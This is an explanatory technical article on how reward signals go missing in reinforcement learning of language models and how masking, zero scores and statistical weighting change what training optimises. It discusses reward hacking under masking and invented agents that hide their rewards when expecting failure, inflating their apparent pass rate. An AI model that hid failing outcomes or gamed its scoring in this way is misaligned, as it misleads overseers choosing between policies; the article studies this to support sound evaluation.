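# Reward signals that agents can make go missing, and what missing-data statistics says about them

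## Rewards that are never recorded

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used the method on robots and game-playing programs, and more recently on language models that solve mathematics problems and write software. Much of the theory assumes that every attempt gets a score. In practice, some scores are missing because a program crashes, an answer runs too long, or nobody is available to grade the attempt. The agent's own behaviour often contributes to these failures.

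Statisticians have long studied missing data, such as unanswered survey questions and missing measurements from patients who drop out of medical trials. They classify missing values by why they are missing and work out what a researcher can still conclude from the remaining values.

### How a reward changes a policy

An agent's behaviour follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the network, with its billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), and an action is a stretch of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps. The model writes code, the environment runs it and returns the output, and this repeats for up to 50 turns, until the model stops or its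 budget runs out. Test programs then inspect the final state, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A policy-gradient method turns such rewards into changes in the weights. For each episode $i$ it computes an advantage $\hat A_i$, which measures how far the reward lay above or below some baseline, and it moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i),$$

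where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to what the agent did in episode $i$. The gradient term points towards weights that would make the episode more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. An episode with an advantage of zero adds nothing.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. In group-relative scoring it comes from other attempts at the same task. The agent tries one task $n$ times, and each attempt gets the advantage

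$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's own reward, $\bar r$ is the average over all $n$ attempts and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of their spread. Attempts above the group's average become more likely and attempts below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts it. Take eight attempts with two passes. The mean is 0.25, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the agent nothing in that round.

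Because the scores are comparative, a missing one changes how the learning algorithm treats the other seven episodes in that group. If one of the six failures is removed, the mean rises to 2/7, each pass gets only +1.58, and each remaining failure gets −0.63.

### Scores that do not arrive

Let $R$ be the reward that an episode earned or would have earned, and let the observation indicator $O$ equal 1 if that reward was recorded and 0 if it is missing. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the same indicator for medical and marketing data. They store the product $O \times R$, which is zero whenever the reward is missing. This is harmless as long as $O$ is stored with it. Without $O$, a missing reward and a failure in a pass/fail setting would both appear as 0.

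Truncated responses are probably the most familiar case with language models. Training software caps the length of an answer in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and cuts off the rest. In the main experiments of *PAEC* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, the cap was 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of responses reached it early in training. The program that checks answers then has no final answer to check, however promising the reasoning was. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes two ways to handle such a response. Engineers can mask it, leaving it out of the training update so that it is neither rewarded nor punished, or they can give it a negative reward. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a training environment for language models, however, a truncated response can still count as correct if the checker can extract an answer from it.

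Rewards can also go missing when a machine crashes. An agent that writes and runs its own code can crash the machine it runs on, but the machine can also fail for unrelated reasons. Pu and colleagues give a score of 0, the same as for a wrong answer, when the agent's code loops forever or uses too much memory. If the server classifies the crash as a server fault, for example because another episode on the same machine used up the memory, the episode is dropped from its group without a score. So $O$ depends partly on the rule for classifying crashes, and one laboratory could record a failure where another would have a missing reward for the same crash.

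Such faults are not rare. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that roughly 16% of a sample of early episodes contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs. Before repairs, timeouts alone invalidated about 6–7% of all episodes. Pu and colleagues report that they did not count the episodes their rule removed, so even the share of episodes with $O = 0$ is unknown for that training run.

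In the remaining case, the evaluator is absent. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves. The scores stop, but the task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The monitor, in their terms, is whatever reveals or withholds the reward, and it may be a person, a sensor or a test program. The agent can act on the monitor as well as on the task. In some of their examples, a reward becomes visible only after the agent presses a button, or only while it stays in an area with instruments. They assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. This assumption rules out tampering that makes the monitor show a false reward.

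### The agent, the learning algorithm and the overseer

Most current systems separate three parties that textbooks treat as one when they say the agent "observes" its reward. The agent acts. The learning algorithm receives the rewards and changes the agent's weights. The overseer, a person or a team, judges the result and decides, for instance, whether the new policy should replace the old one. The software in *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has much of this separation: the agent works in a sandbox, a verifier examines the files it leaves there and produces the reward, and a training engine elsewhere updates the weights. A language model in such a system can be trained without ever reading its own reward, which affects it only by changing its weights.

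The learning algorithm can skip an unscored episode and continue with the rest of the batch, but an overseer who wants to know how often the agent succeeds can't leave it out, because unscored episodes are part of what the agent does.

The division can also be less clear. *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which an AI agent ran most of the development of a coding model. Humans required every verdict to be pass, fail or unjudged, and the agent chose which kinds of failure counted as unjudgeable. The agent was a different model from the one in training, so an AI set part of the rule for $O$, but not the AI whose scores depended on it.

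### Rubin's three classes

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that values went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data, and his answer led to the standard classification. Let $X$ be everything recorded about an episode except its reward: the task, transcript, length and time of day.

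- Missing completely at random: $P(O=1 \mid X, R) = P(O=1)$. Whether a reward is missing has nothing to do with any variable, seen or unseen. Example: a disk fault wipes one score in ten, whichever episodes they belong to.
- Missing at random: $P(O=1 \mid X, R) = P(O=1 \mid X)$. Given what was recorded, whether a reward is missing does not depend on its value. Example: the test server times out more often on database tasks than on spreadsheet tasks, the log shows the type of each task, and within a type passes and failures vanish equally often.
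- Missing not at random: $P(O=1 \mid X, R)$ varies with $R$ even after accounting for $X$. Example: among tasks that look alike in the log, the agent's program crashes the test server more often when its solution is wrong.

The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because such data can be missing in a very systematic way. A textbook section, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates the three terms with a weighing scale. If the scale's battery dies, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, they are missing at random, provided that someone recorded the surface and nothing else affects which readings are lost. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not at random.

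Statisticians have disagreed about what "missing at random" means. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that some authors apply the term only to the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, as Rubin did, while most apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. They describe an exchange between Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle about a data set with no missing values, in which large or small values could have been more likely to go missing. Heitjan called the data missing at random and Diggle disagreed. Diggle's reading is more useful for training, because a batch with every reward recorded can still come from an agent whose failures tend to go unrecorded, and the next batch may have missing rewards.

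Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that an analyst cannot tell from recorded data alone whether values are missing at random or missing not at random. The analyst also needs to know how the gaps arose. They give the example of film viewers who rate only the films they enjoyed. Comedy and horror both receive only five-star ratings, so the two genres look equally popular whatever viewers think of them.

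### Censoring and identification

Censoring is a form of missing data in which observation stops before the outcome is known. If a patient leaves a study early, the record is complete up to that day and empty afterwards. A length cap censors a model's answer in the same way, since an analyst can read the text up to the last permitted token but knows only that the full answer would have been longer. Censoring is informative when the stopping time carries information about the unseen outcome. Wang and colleagues give the example of intensive-care records of sepsis, where patients who died had shorter records and typically had higher severity scores. The patients still under observation at later times are therefore a healthier group than the full group at the start.

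A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected, plus the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Sampling error is a separate problem, which shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a fifth of all rewards are missing. If they are missing completely at random, the pass rate among scored episodes converges to the true pass rate as episodes accumulate, so the true rate is identified. Without any assumption about why they are missing, the true rate is not identified, because another million episodes would add another 200,000 missing rewards and the pass rate among the unscored episodes would still be unknown. Assuming that rewards are missing at random helps a great deal but does not guarantee identification. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) observe in *Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* that some quantities remain unidentifiable under this assumption even in simple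 models. The usual arguments for identification also require positivity, meaning that every relevant kind of case has some chance of having its reward recorded.

### A cause of missingness that training can change

Ma and colleagues note that voters of one party may be less willing to answer pollsters, and that school records are more often incomplete for low-achieving students. Such patterns distort an estimate, but they don't change because an analyst has computed it.

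In training, the probability of a missing reward depends on the policy. It can be written as $P_\theta(O=0 \mid X, R)$, where $\theta$ is the same set of parameters that the learning algorithm updates. In *GlyphBench*, training cut the share of responses that hit a 32K-token cap from 22.55% to 6.54%, while the average response shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The truncation rate in *PAEC* also fell as the model adapted to its budget. But *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that masking more of the truncated responses made a coding model's outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit. These changes can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because each update favours whatever the scored episodes had in common, which can also affect how long episodes run or how often they crash.

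This conflicts with a condition in Rubin's paper that survey analysts seldom have to worry about. For inference based on the likelihood (the probability of the recorded data under each candidate value of the unknown quantity), Rubin sets two conditions for ignoring the cause of the gaps. The values must be missing at random, and the unknown numbers that govern the gaps must be "distinct" from those that govern the outcomes. Roughly, learning one set must give no information about the other. A pollster can often defend this second condition, but it is hard to defend for a trained policy, because one set of weights produces both the outcomes and the gaps, and an update that makes the agent better at a task may also make it crash less. A correction for missing rewards may therefore be wrong for this week's policy, however well it fitted last week's episodes.

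### Two policies and 200 blanks

Suppose that an overseer has to choose between an old policy and a new one, each with 1,000 episodes. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Episodes | Scored | Passes | Missing | Pass rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| New | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 75% |

If a disk fault wiped the 200 scores, 75% is a fair estimate of the new policy's pass rate, and the overseer should probably prefer that policy. If wrong solutions tended to crash the test server, 75% is too high. Missing outcomes can also be better than the recorded ones. Wei and colleagues describe online shops whose largest sales go missing because the customer clicks on a phone and buys on a computer. Similarly, a long, careful answer cut off by a length cap might well have been right. The new policy's record shows 600 passes, 200 failures and 200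 blanks in every case, so the overseer can't tell from the record alone which policy is better.

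## What training maximises when missing rewards are dropped, scored as failures or penalised

An overseer can leave 200 missing scores unresolved while investigating their causes, but a learning algorithm has to handle every unscored episode at the next update. It can drop the episode, score it as a failure, or penalise it more than a failure, and each choice changes what training maximises. Most of the evidence comes from truncated responses, because they are common and several teams have trained the same model under more than one of these treatments.

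### Two ways to raise one accuracy figure

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, gave truncated responses a reward of 0 and worked out what training then maximises. For a single problem, let $p$ be the probability that the model finishes its answer within the cap, and let $m$ be the accuracy of the answers it finishes. The expected score is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[OR] = P(O=1)\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid O=1] = p\,m.$$

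Overall accuracy $J$ is the share of answers finished times the accuracy of finished answers. The new policy in the example record has $p = 0.8$ and $m = 0.75$, so $J = 0.60$, below the old policy's 0.70.

The identity also holds for a whole test set. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about people's preferences, describes a run of 8,640 tasks with 8,455 complete responses, of which 7,211 were correct. Accuracy was 85.29% among complete responses and 83.46% among all tasks. The second figure is the first multiplied by 97.86%, the share of responses that were complete. The gap is wider for a stricter score, which counts how often a model gets all six tasks in a group right. The 185 truncated responses were spread over 144 of the 1,440 groups, and the stricter score was 38.73% among complete groups and 34.86% among all groups.

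Training can therefore raise overall accuracy by making the model finish more answers or get more of the finished ones right. In one run by He and colleagues with a cap of about 8,000 tokens (8K), roughly 40% of responses were truncated at the start. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose, mainly because truncation fell sharply, while the accuracy of finished answers dropped steeply. The accuracy of finished answers began to improve slightly only later. The early drop could have occurred without the model reasoning worse, because harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the share of hard problems among finished answers rises as more long answers finish.

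### What masking climbs

With a score of zero for truncation, training follows the gradient of $J$. By the product rule this is

$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla p.$$

The first term makes finished answers more accurate and the second makes more answers finish.

In one common form, masking removes truncated answers from the baseline average as well as from the update. The baseline then estimates $m$ instead of $J$, and the expected update is

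$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\,O\,(R-m)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\big].$$

To see what $g$ climbs, recall that the gradient of an expected score $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is $\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ whenever $f$ depends only on the response. Setting $f = O$ gives $\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[O\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, and setting $f = OR$ gives $\nabla(pm) = \mathbb{E}[OR\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. Subtract $m$ times the first equation from the second:

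$$g = \nabla(pm) - m\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla m.$$

So with masking, training maximises $m$, the accuracy of finished answers, and no longer rewards finishing. The share of answers that finish can rise or fall as a side effect of changes that raise $m$.

There is another way to describe the same update. Suppose the algorithm kept each truncated answer and gave it a reward of exactly $m$. Its advantage would be zero and the average would still be $m$, so nothing would change. Masking in effect treats an unfinished answer as being as good as the average finished one. Statisticians call this mean imputation. In general, if the algorithm assigns truncated answers a fixed value $v$, the expected update is

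$$p\,\nabla m + (m-v)\,\nabla p,$$

and the treatments differ only in $v$. Masking sets $v = m$, a zero score sets $v = 0$, and a penalty sets $v$ below zero.

### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose that on one problem the model's answer is correct with probability 0.1, wrong with probability 0.5 and truncated with probability 0.4. These figures are invented. The policy is a softmax, which stores one adjustable number per outcome and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The advantages are not divided by a standard deviation. The changes below are first-order, meaning that each is the slope at the starting point times a step of size 1.

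Under masking, $m = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6$. A correct answer has an advantage of 5/6 and a wrong one −1/6. Weighted by how often each occurs, this adds 1/12 to the number for correct answers, subtracts 1/12 from the number for wrong ones and leaves the number for truncation alone. The truncated share nevertheless rises by about 0.013. Wrong answers hold half of the probability and correct ones a tenth, so the same-sized change takes more from the wrong answers than it adds to the correct ones, and truncation picks up part of the difference. Writing $\pi_c$, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_t$ for the three probabilities, the change in the truncated share is

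$$\pi_t\cdot\frac{\pi_c\,\pi_w}{\pi_c+\pi_w}\cdot(\pi_w-\pi_c),$$

which is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

| Treatment of a truncated answer | Value $v$ | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, average over finished answers | 1/6 | +0.012 | −0.025 | +0.013 |
| Masked, average over all answers | 0.1 | +0.012 | −0.019 | +0.007 |
| Scored zero | 0 | +0.012 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
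| Penalised at −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.014 | +0.039 | −0.053 |

The share of correct answers grows by nearly the same amount in every row, but the policy moves towards different kinds of failure. Under masking, wrong answers become less common, and unfinished ones make up part of the difference. Under the penalty, unfinished answers become less common, and wrong ones make up most of the difference, because an unfinished answer now scores lower than a wrong one.

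In this small model, if training keeps following the masked gradient, the truncated share rises to about 0.47, at which point correct and wrong answers are equally common, and then falls. A zero score doesn't always reduce truncation. If 80% of answers are wrong, 10% correct and 10% truncated, the truncated share rises by about 0.005 under a zero score and 0.006 under masking, because the wrong answers, which are much more common, lose the most probability either way.

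### Skywork's three-way comparison

He and colleagues worried that a zero score might punish good reasoning for being long, so they tested masking. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They capped responses at 8K tokens and used 16 responses per problem and a batch size of 256. One version scored truncated responses as zero. A second left them out of both the group average and the update. A third counted them as zeros in the average but left them out of the update.

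| Treatment | Truncated share | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | fell | rose | fell sharply early on |
| Masked, average over finished answers | rose steadily | fell | kept rising |
| Masked, average over all answers | between the other two | rose | fell sharply early on |

An engineer who plotted only the last column would pick the second version, even though its overall accuracy was getting worse. He et al. think this looks like a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. The description fits because the quantity being optimised rose while accuracy fell. However, no individual score was false, and the curves would look the same whether or not anything inside the model represented the cap.

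The third version's middle position also follows from the algebra. Its baseline is $J$, so $v = J$ and the expected update is $p\,\nabla m + (1-p)\,m\,\nabla p$. The fraction of the finishing term, $m\,\nabla p$, that it keeps equals the share of answers that are truncated. It keeps 40% of the term when 40% of answers run over the cap, and almost none when truncation is rare.

The softmax example explains only part of the result. It predicts that the truncated share rises when most finished answers are wrong, but it also predicts that the share of correct answers always rises, whereas overall accuracy fell in the second version. For accuracy to fall, changes that raise $m$ must also cut $p$ by enough to outweigh the gain. Extra checking could do this, since it makes an answer less likely to finish but more likely to be right if it does. The finished-answer curve may also overstate how well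 the masked version reasons, because the average would rise without any better reasoning if hard problems dropped out of the finished pool as truncation grew.

The team then tested all three versions on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, with 32 attempts per problem and a cap of 32K tokens, at which truncation is rare. All three reached the same accuracy, so the improvement that masking had made to finished answers under the short cap did not carry over. He and colleagues suggest that the growing number of masked responses left too little data in each update. They kept the zero score for their released models. In the first stage of training one of these models, the average length of its answers fell from about 12.5K to 5.4K tokens, with comparable accuracy on the same test. Later stages with higher caps made the answers longer again and improved them.

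### Does masking only remove the pressure to be brief?

The Skywork result has a simpler possible explanation. Scoring truncated answers as zero pushes a model to write less. Masking them removes that pressure, so answers grow to the length the reasoning needs and more of them hit a cap that was already too low. If this is right, masking is harmless and the problem is the low cap.

If that were the full explanation, the extra thinking should help once the model has enough tokens to finish. It didn't in Skywork's test at 32K tokens, though other teams' results are more mixed.

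The best case for masking comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Like Skywork, *DAPO* argues that punishing sound reasoning for its length adds noise. Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary group-relative training reached 30% on AIME 2024. Adding masking raised this to 36% and made training much steadier, so masking isn't always harmful. But the final recipe also penalised length, with a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the hard limit of 20,480. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when this was added. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer that used the whole allowance would score zero in total.

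*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking over-length responses with giving them a negative reward, at four successive length caps. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of early responses exceeded the cap. It helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and hurt at 32K. After the last stage, the masked model scored 70.2% on AIME 2024 and the unmasked one 71.4%. The reported standard deviation of such a score is about 0.7 points, so chance could account for that gap. The gap was larger on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark (45.1% against 48.0%). Doubling the test cap to 64K gave both models room to finish and halved the AIME gap (72.4% against 73.0%), which suggests that some of the masked model's deficit came from unfinished answers. The programming gap stayed at three points, so here too the masked model, which writes longer answers, did not overtake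 the unmasked one when given more room.

The clear benefit at 8K is hard to reconcile with Skywork's null result at the same cap. The starting models differed, and the alternative to masking was a negative reward in one case and zero in the other. Either difference could matter.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the length cap on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Masking again helped a good deal at 8K and little at 20K. At 20K the masked models wrote longer answers than the unmasked ones, as both readings would predict. At 8K they wrote shorter ones, which does not fit well with the idea that masking only removes a restraint on length. Many truncated answers at 20K were stuck in repetition and would never have ended. Liu and colleagues found that the share of truncated answers stuck this way was lower with the mask and stayed low,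 even though masking spares such answers any punishment. Their explanation is that a model punished for being cut off has trouble learning when an answer is complete.

A result in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* supports the simpler reading. Masking only 30% of eligible truncated responses made a coding model's outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them. By the algebra above, a 30% mask leaves most of the finishing term in place, so growth should have stayed closer to the unmasked rate. The answers of the study's Qwen 3 models also grew longer under ordinary training. So something other than the mask was pushing length up, and modestly weakening the finishing term was apparently enough for it to take effect.

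In the same study, accuracy under full masking rose quickly, peaked and then declined, while lighter masking took longer to reach a higher peak. The study's remedy, conditional masking, considers a response that hits the cap for masking only if it is not already known to be wrong and its last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them. It then masks the response with a set probability. This was steadier than masking everything or nothing. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method under a 4K cap led the next-best method on LiveCodeBench by 2.9 points at 4K and by 3.6 points at 8K, so in this case longer thinking did help when the cap was raised. The full method also changed the sampling temperature and two other settings, so the gain can't be credited to masking alone.

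A third mechanism may be at work in all these runs. *Cliff* (2026), which presents a method that learns from the first mistake in a response, also analyses length under group-relative scoring. It concludes that training lengthens answers if and only if correct answers are longer than incorrect ones. With masking, only finished answers enter that comparison. Masking could therefore shorten answers in runs where the correct finished answers are shorter than the incorrect ones, and lengthen them in runs where the correct ones are longer, with nothing to stop the growth at the cap.

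The simpler reading is therefore partly right: removing the pressure to finish matters, and some models lengthen their answers as soon as it eases. But this does not explain why the extra length so often failed to help when the cap was raised. Logging truncation separately for each problem would help to distinguish the mechanisms. The softmax example predicts that masking raises the truncated share on problems where most finished answers are wrong and lowers it where most are right, whereas a general easing of the pressure to finish would raise it on both.

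### Groups with too little left to compare

Masking can also stop a model from learning. In *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes turning on the mask because guides recommended it. Most responses needed to be long and routinely hit the cap, so the mask discarded most of the batch. Each group had too few finished answers left to differ from one another, so every advantage went to zero and the reward curve went flat. The training loss showed no sign of the cause. Verma advises raising the cap in such cases, masking only where truncation is abnormal, and always knowing what fraction of the batch a setting removes.

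Suppose answers are sampled in groups of eight, and each answer is truncated with probability 0.8, correct with probability 0.1 and wrong with probability 0.1. If truncated answers score zero, a group provides a training signal when it has at least one correct answer and at least one that isn't, which happens 57% of the time. If they are masked, the group needs at least one correct and one wrong answer among those that finished, which happens 31% of the time.

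Sometimes only part of a reward is missing. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems into one response, so a response cut off during the third problem may already contain answers to the first two. In one of its examples, no response finishes all three problems, but scoring the completed answers still gives some responses positive advantages and others negative ones. Dropping every truncated response would discard this training signal. The paper recommends tracking the fraction of groups in which responses receive different accuracy rewards, because neither the average reward nor the truncation rate shows whether there is anything to learn from.

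### Zero scores and length penalties

Scoring over-long answers as zero turns the cap into a length penalty, which some engineers want. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA set out to shorten the answers of DeepSeek-R1-7B using only a 4,000-token cap and a reward of zero beyond it. Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because all 16 were too long. Standard group-relative training shortened the answers, but accuracy fell steadily.

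The team traced the loss to the optimisation method instead of the zero score. Harsh truncation made the advantages noisier, so they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of one group. They also replaced problems on which every response had the same score, and loosened a limit on how much an update may raise the probability of unlikely tokens. With these changes, answers became over 70% shorter and accuracy recovered fully. Without the replacement problems, length had settled near 2,000 tokens, half the cap, because easy problems with short answers dominated the batch.

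Zero scores can also remove an incentive to write long responses. Under some settings, the training signal in *Cliff* can reward a response just for getting longer, and *Cliff* found that treating any response over the cap as entirely wrong was necessary for stable training. *DAPO* had found that penalising truncation destabilised training. Both findings can hold if the effect of penalising truncation depends on how much reward a long response can get in other ways.

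*Visual Parallel Search* (2026) directly tested giving unfinished attempts a score of zero, using a system that answers questions about large images by inspecting them piece by piece. The control group did not mask unfinished attempts but gave them whatever reward the ordinary answer check produced. After 40 updates, the zero-score version answered 151 of 200 questions correctly and left 14 unfinished, while the control answered 139 correctly and left 22 unfinished. If accuracy on finished answers had stayed at the control's 78.1%, the higher finishing rate would account for about half of the six-point gain. The rest comes from the rise in that accuracy to 81.2%, though the paper warns that the two versions finished different sets of questions. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and each version was ahead at some point during training.

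A penalty of $\lambda$ for truncation makes the update $p\,\nabla m + (m+\lambda)\,\nabla p$. On a problem that the model never solves, $m$ is zero, so a zero score for truncation gives the model no incentive to finish. A penalty does, and the easiest way to avoid it is to give a quick wrong answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows a related effect with a method that scales rewards down as answers grow. When the scaling was strongest, training mostly shortened answers instead of improving them. As it weakened, answers grew longer and more accurate, until extra length brought no meaningful gain.

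*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) surveys some ways around this. ThinkPrune scores answers over a length cap as zero and lowers the cap in rounds, while LEASH sets a target length and strengthens the penalty only while answers exceed it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the length penalty applies only to correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

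### What a truncated answer would have been worth

The choice of $v$ depends first on what the cap is for. If users will face the same cap, an unfinished answer is useless to them, so its correct score is zero. Masking then optimises the wrong quantity, however good the finished answers become. If brevity is also valuable in itself, because long answers are expensive or slow, a penalty can account for that, provided someone checks whether wrong answers are replacing unfinished ones.

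The cap often exists only to save compute during training. The sensible $v$ is then the reward that truncated answers would have earned with more room, which depends on the cap. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 32K and 64K tokens and found similar truncation rates. Most answers that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, so few would have finished with a higher limit, and a score of zero at 32K is close to what they would have earned. At 8K, many truncated answers are probably sound reasoning that needed more space, and zero is too harsh. That would explain why masking helped at short caps in two of the studies above but helped less or did harm at long ones.

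Masking assumes that truncated answers are as good as finished ones, which is rarely plausible when answers are cut off for length. The assumption is more plausible when something outside the agent causes the missing reward, as in some crashed episodes. It does little damage when few responses are affected and their number isn't growing.

Engineers can also prevent missing rewards instead of choosing a value for them. The main recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupts the model at a random point between 10K and 12K tokens by inserting a phrase to signal that time is up. The model can then answer from the reasoning it has so far, which gives the checker something to score. In a comparison that used 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing these interruptions with a length penalty brought no improvement.

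## Missing at random, and how an agent's private knowledge breaks it

Dropping an unscored episode, scoring it zero and penalising it all assign the missing reward a value without trying to learn what it was. Statisticians usually try to estimate the missing reward from scored cases that resemble the unscored ones, which works when rewards are missing at random.

### The assumption for states and actions

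In reinforcement learning, the record of an episode consists mainly of states and actions. The state $S$ is the situation the agent faces, such as the task and the text so far, and the action $A$ is what it does next. With these in place of $X$, Rubin's condition for missing at random becomes

$$P(O=1\mid S,A,R)=P(O=1\mid S,A).$$

Wang and colleagues define missing at random for long sequences in which observation can stop permanently at any step. The chance of stopping may depend on the whole recorded history, but not on the next reward or the next state.

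The paper proves that an ordinary estimate of a policy's value, computed only from the observed steps, converges to the right answer under this assumption and can be biased without it. The estimator learns a value for each state and then averages over a chosen set of starting states, so states with many missing rewards keep their proper weight, whereas a raw pass rate gives them too little.

In another simulation, higher rewards made observation more likely to stop. The estimate was too low by about 0.60 on average with 500 sequences and by 0.61 with 1,000. The 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 sequences but only 82% of the time with 1,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias.

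### Inverse-probability weighting

Let $e(X)=P(O=1\mid X)$ be the chance that an episode with record $X$ gets a score. If similar episodes get scores half of the time, each scored one should count twice, once for itself and once for a missing episode like it. Inverse-probability weighting applies this to every episode:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{O_iR_i}{e(X_i)}.$$

To see why it works, average over $O$ first:

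$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{OR}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[R\,\frac{P(O=1\mid X,R)}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}[R].$$

The last step uses the assumption, which makes the numerator equal to $e(X)$. It also needs positivity, because the formula divides by $e(X)$.

*Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when some recording probabilities are small, since a few episodes then carry huge weights. It also describes combining the weights with a model that predicts the reward from the record. This combination is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer in the long run if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct, though it still assumes that rewards are missing at random.

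### Three agents, one record

Three invented agents each produce the example record of 1,000 episodes, 800 scores and 600 passes. Here, an agent "hides" a reward if its behaviour leaves the reward missing, whether or not the agent is trying to.

The random hider loses one reward in five regardless of the task or the result. Its true pass rate is 75%, compared with 70% for the old policy.

The hard-task hider loses more rewards on tasks that the log labels as hard. It gets scores on 480 of its 500 easy tasks, with 432 passes, and on 320 of its 500 hard tasks, with 168 passes. Among tasks with the same label, it loses passes and failures at the same rate, so each scored easy episode gets a weight of 500/480, or about 1.04, and each scored hard one gets 500/320, or about 1.56. The 432 passes then count as 450 and the 168 as 262.5, which gives a pass rate of 71.25%. The raw figure of 75% was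 too high because easy tasks made up 60% of the scored episodes but only half of all episodes. The remaining lead of 1.25 points over the old policy could easily be chance with samples of this size.

The low-confidence hider hides its reward when it expects to fail, and only 20% of its hidden episodes would have passed. That adds 40 passes to the 600, so the true pass rate is 64%, well below the old policy's. Suppose also that its log has the same split between easy and hard tasks as the hard-task hider's.

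| Task label | Scored | Passes among scored | Hidden | Hidden passes, hard-task hider | Hidden passes, low-confidence hider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 480 | 432 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Hard | 320 | 168 | 180 | 94.5 | 36 |
| All | 800 | 600 | 200 | 112.5 | 40 |

Weighting by task label gives 71.25% for both agents, which is right for one and more than seven points too high for the other. Standard implementations of weighting assume missing at random by default, as *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* warns epidemiologists, so the software wouldn't flag the error. The low-confidence hider gets scores for 600 of its 640 passes, so each recorded pass should count 640/600 times. But an analyst can't calculate that weight without knowing how many hidden episodes passed.

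### From self-knowledge to missing rewards

How likely is it that a real agent would resemble the low-confidence hider? Let $C$ be the agent's estimate of its own chance of success. It need not be a conscious belief or anything the agent could report, only some internal quantity that tracks success. If hiding depends on the reward only through $C$ and the record, then

$$P(O=0\mid X,R)=\sum_c P(O=0\mid X,C=c)\;P(C=c\mid X,R).$$

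Suppose that, among episodes with the same record, the agent hides less often when $C$ is high, and $C$ tends to be higher in passes than in failures. The sum is then larger for failures, so rewards are missing not at random. For example, the low-confidence hider hides 6% of its passes and 44% of its failures. This argument has three premises, and each is open to dispute.

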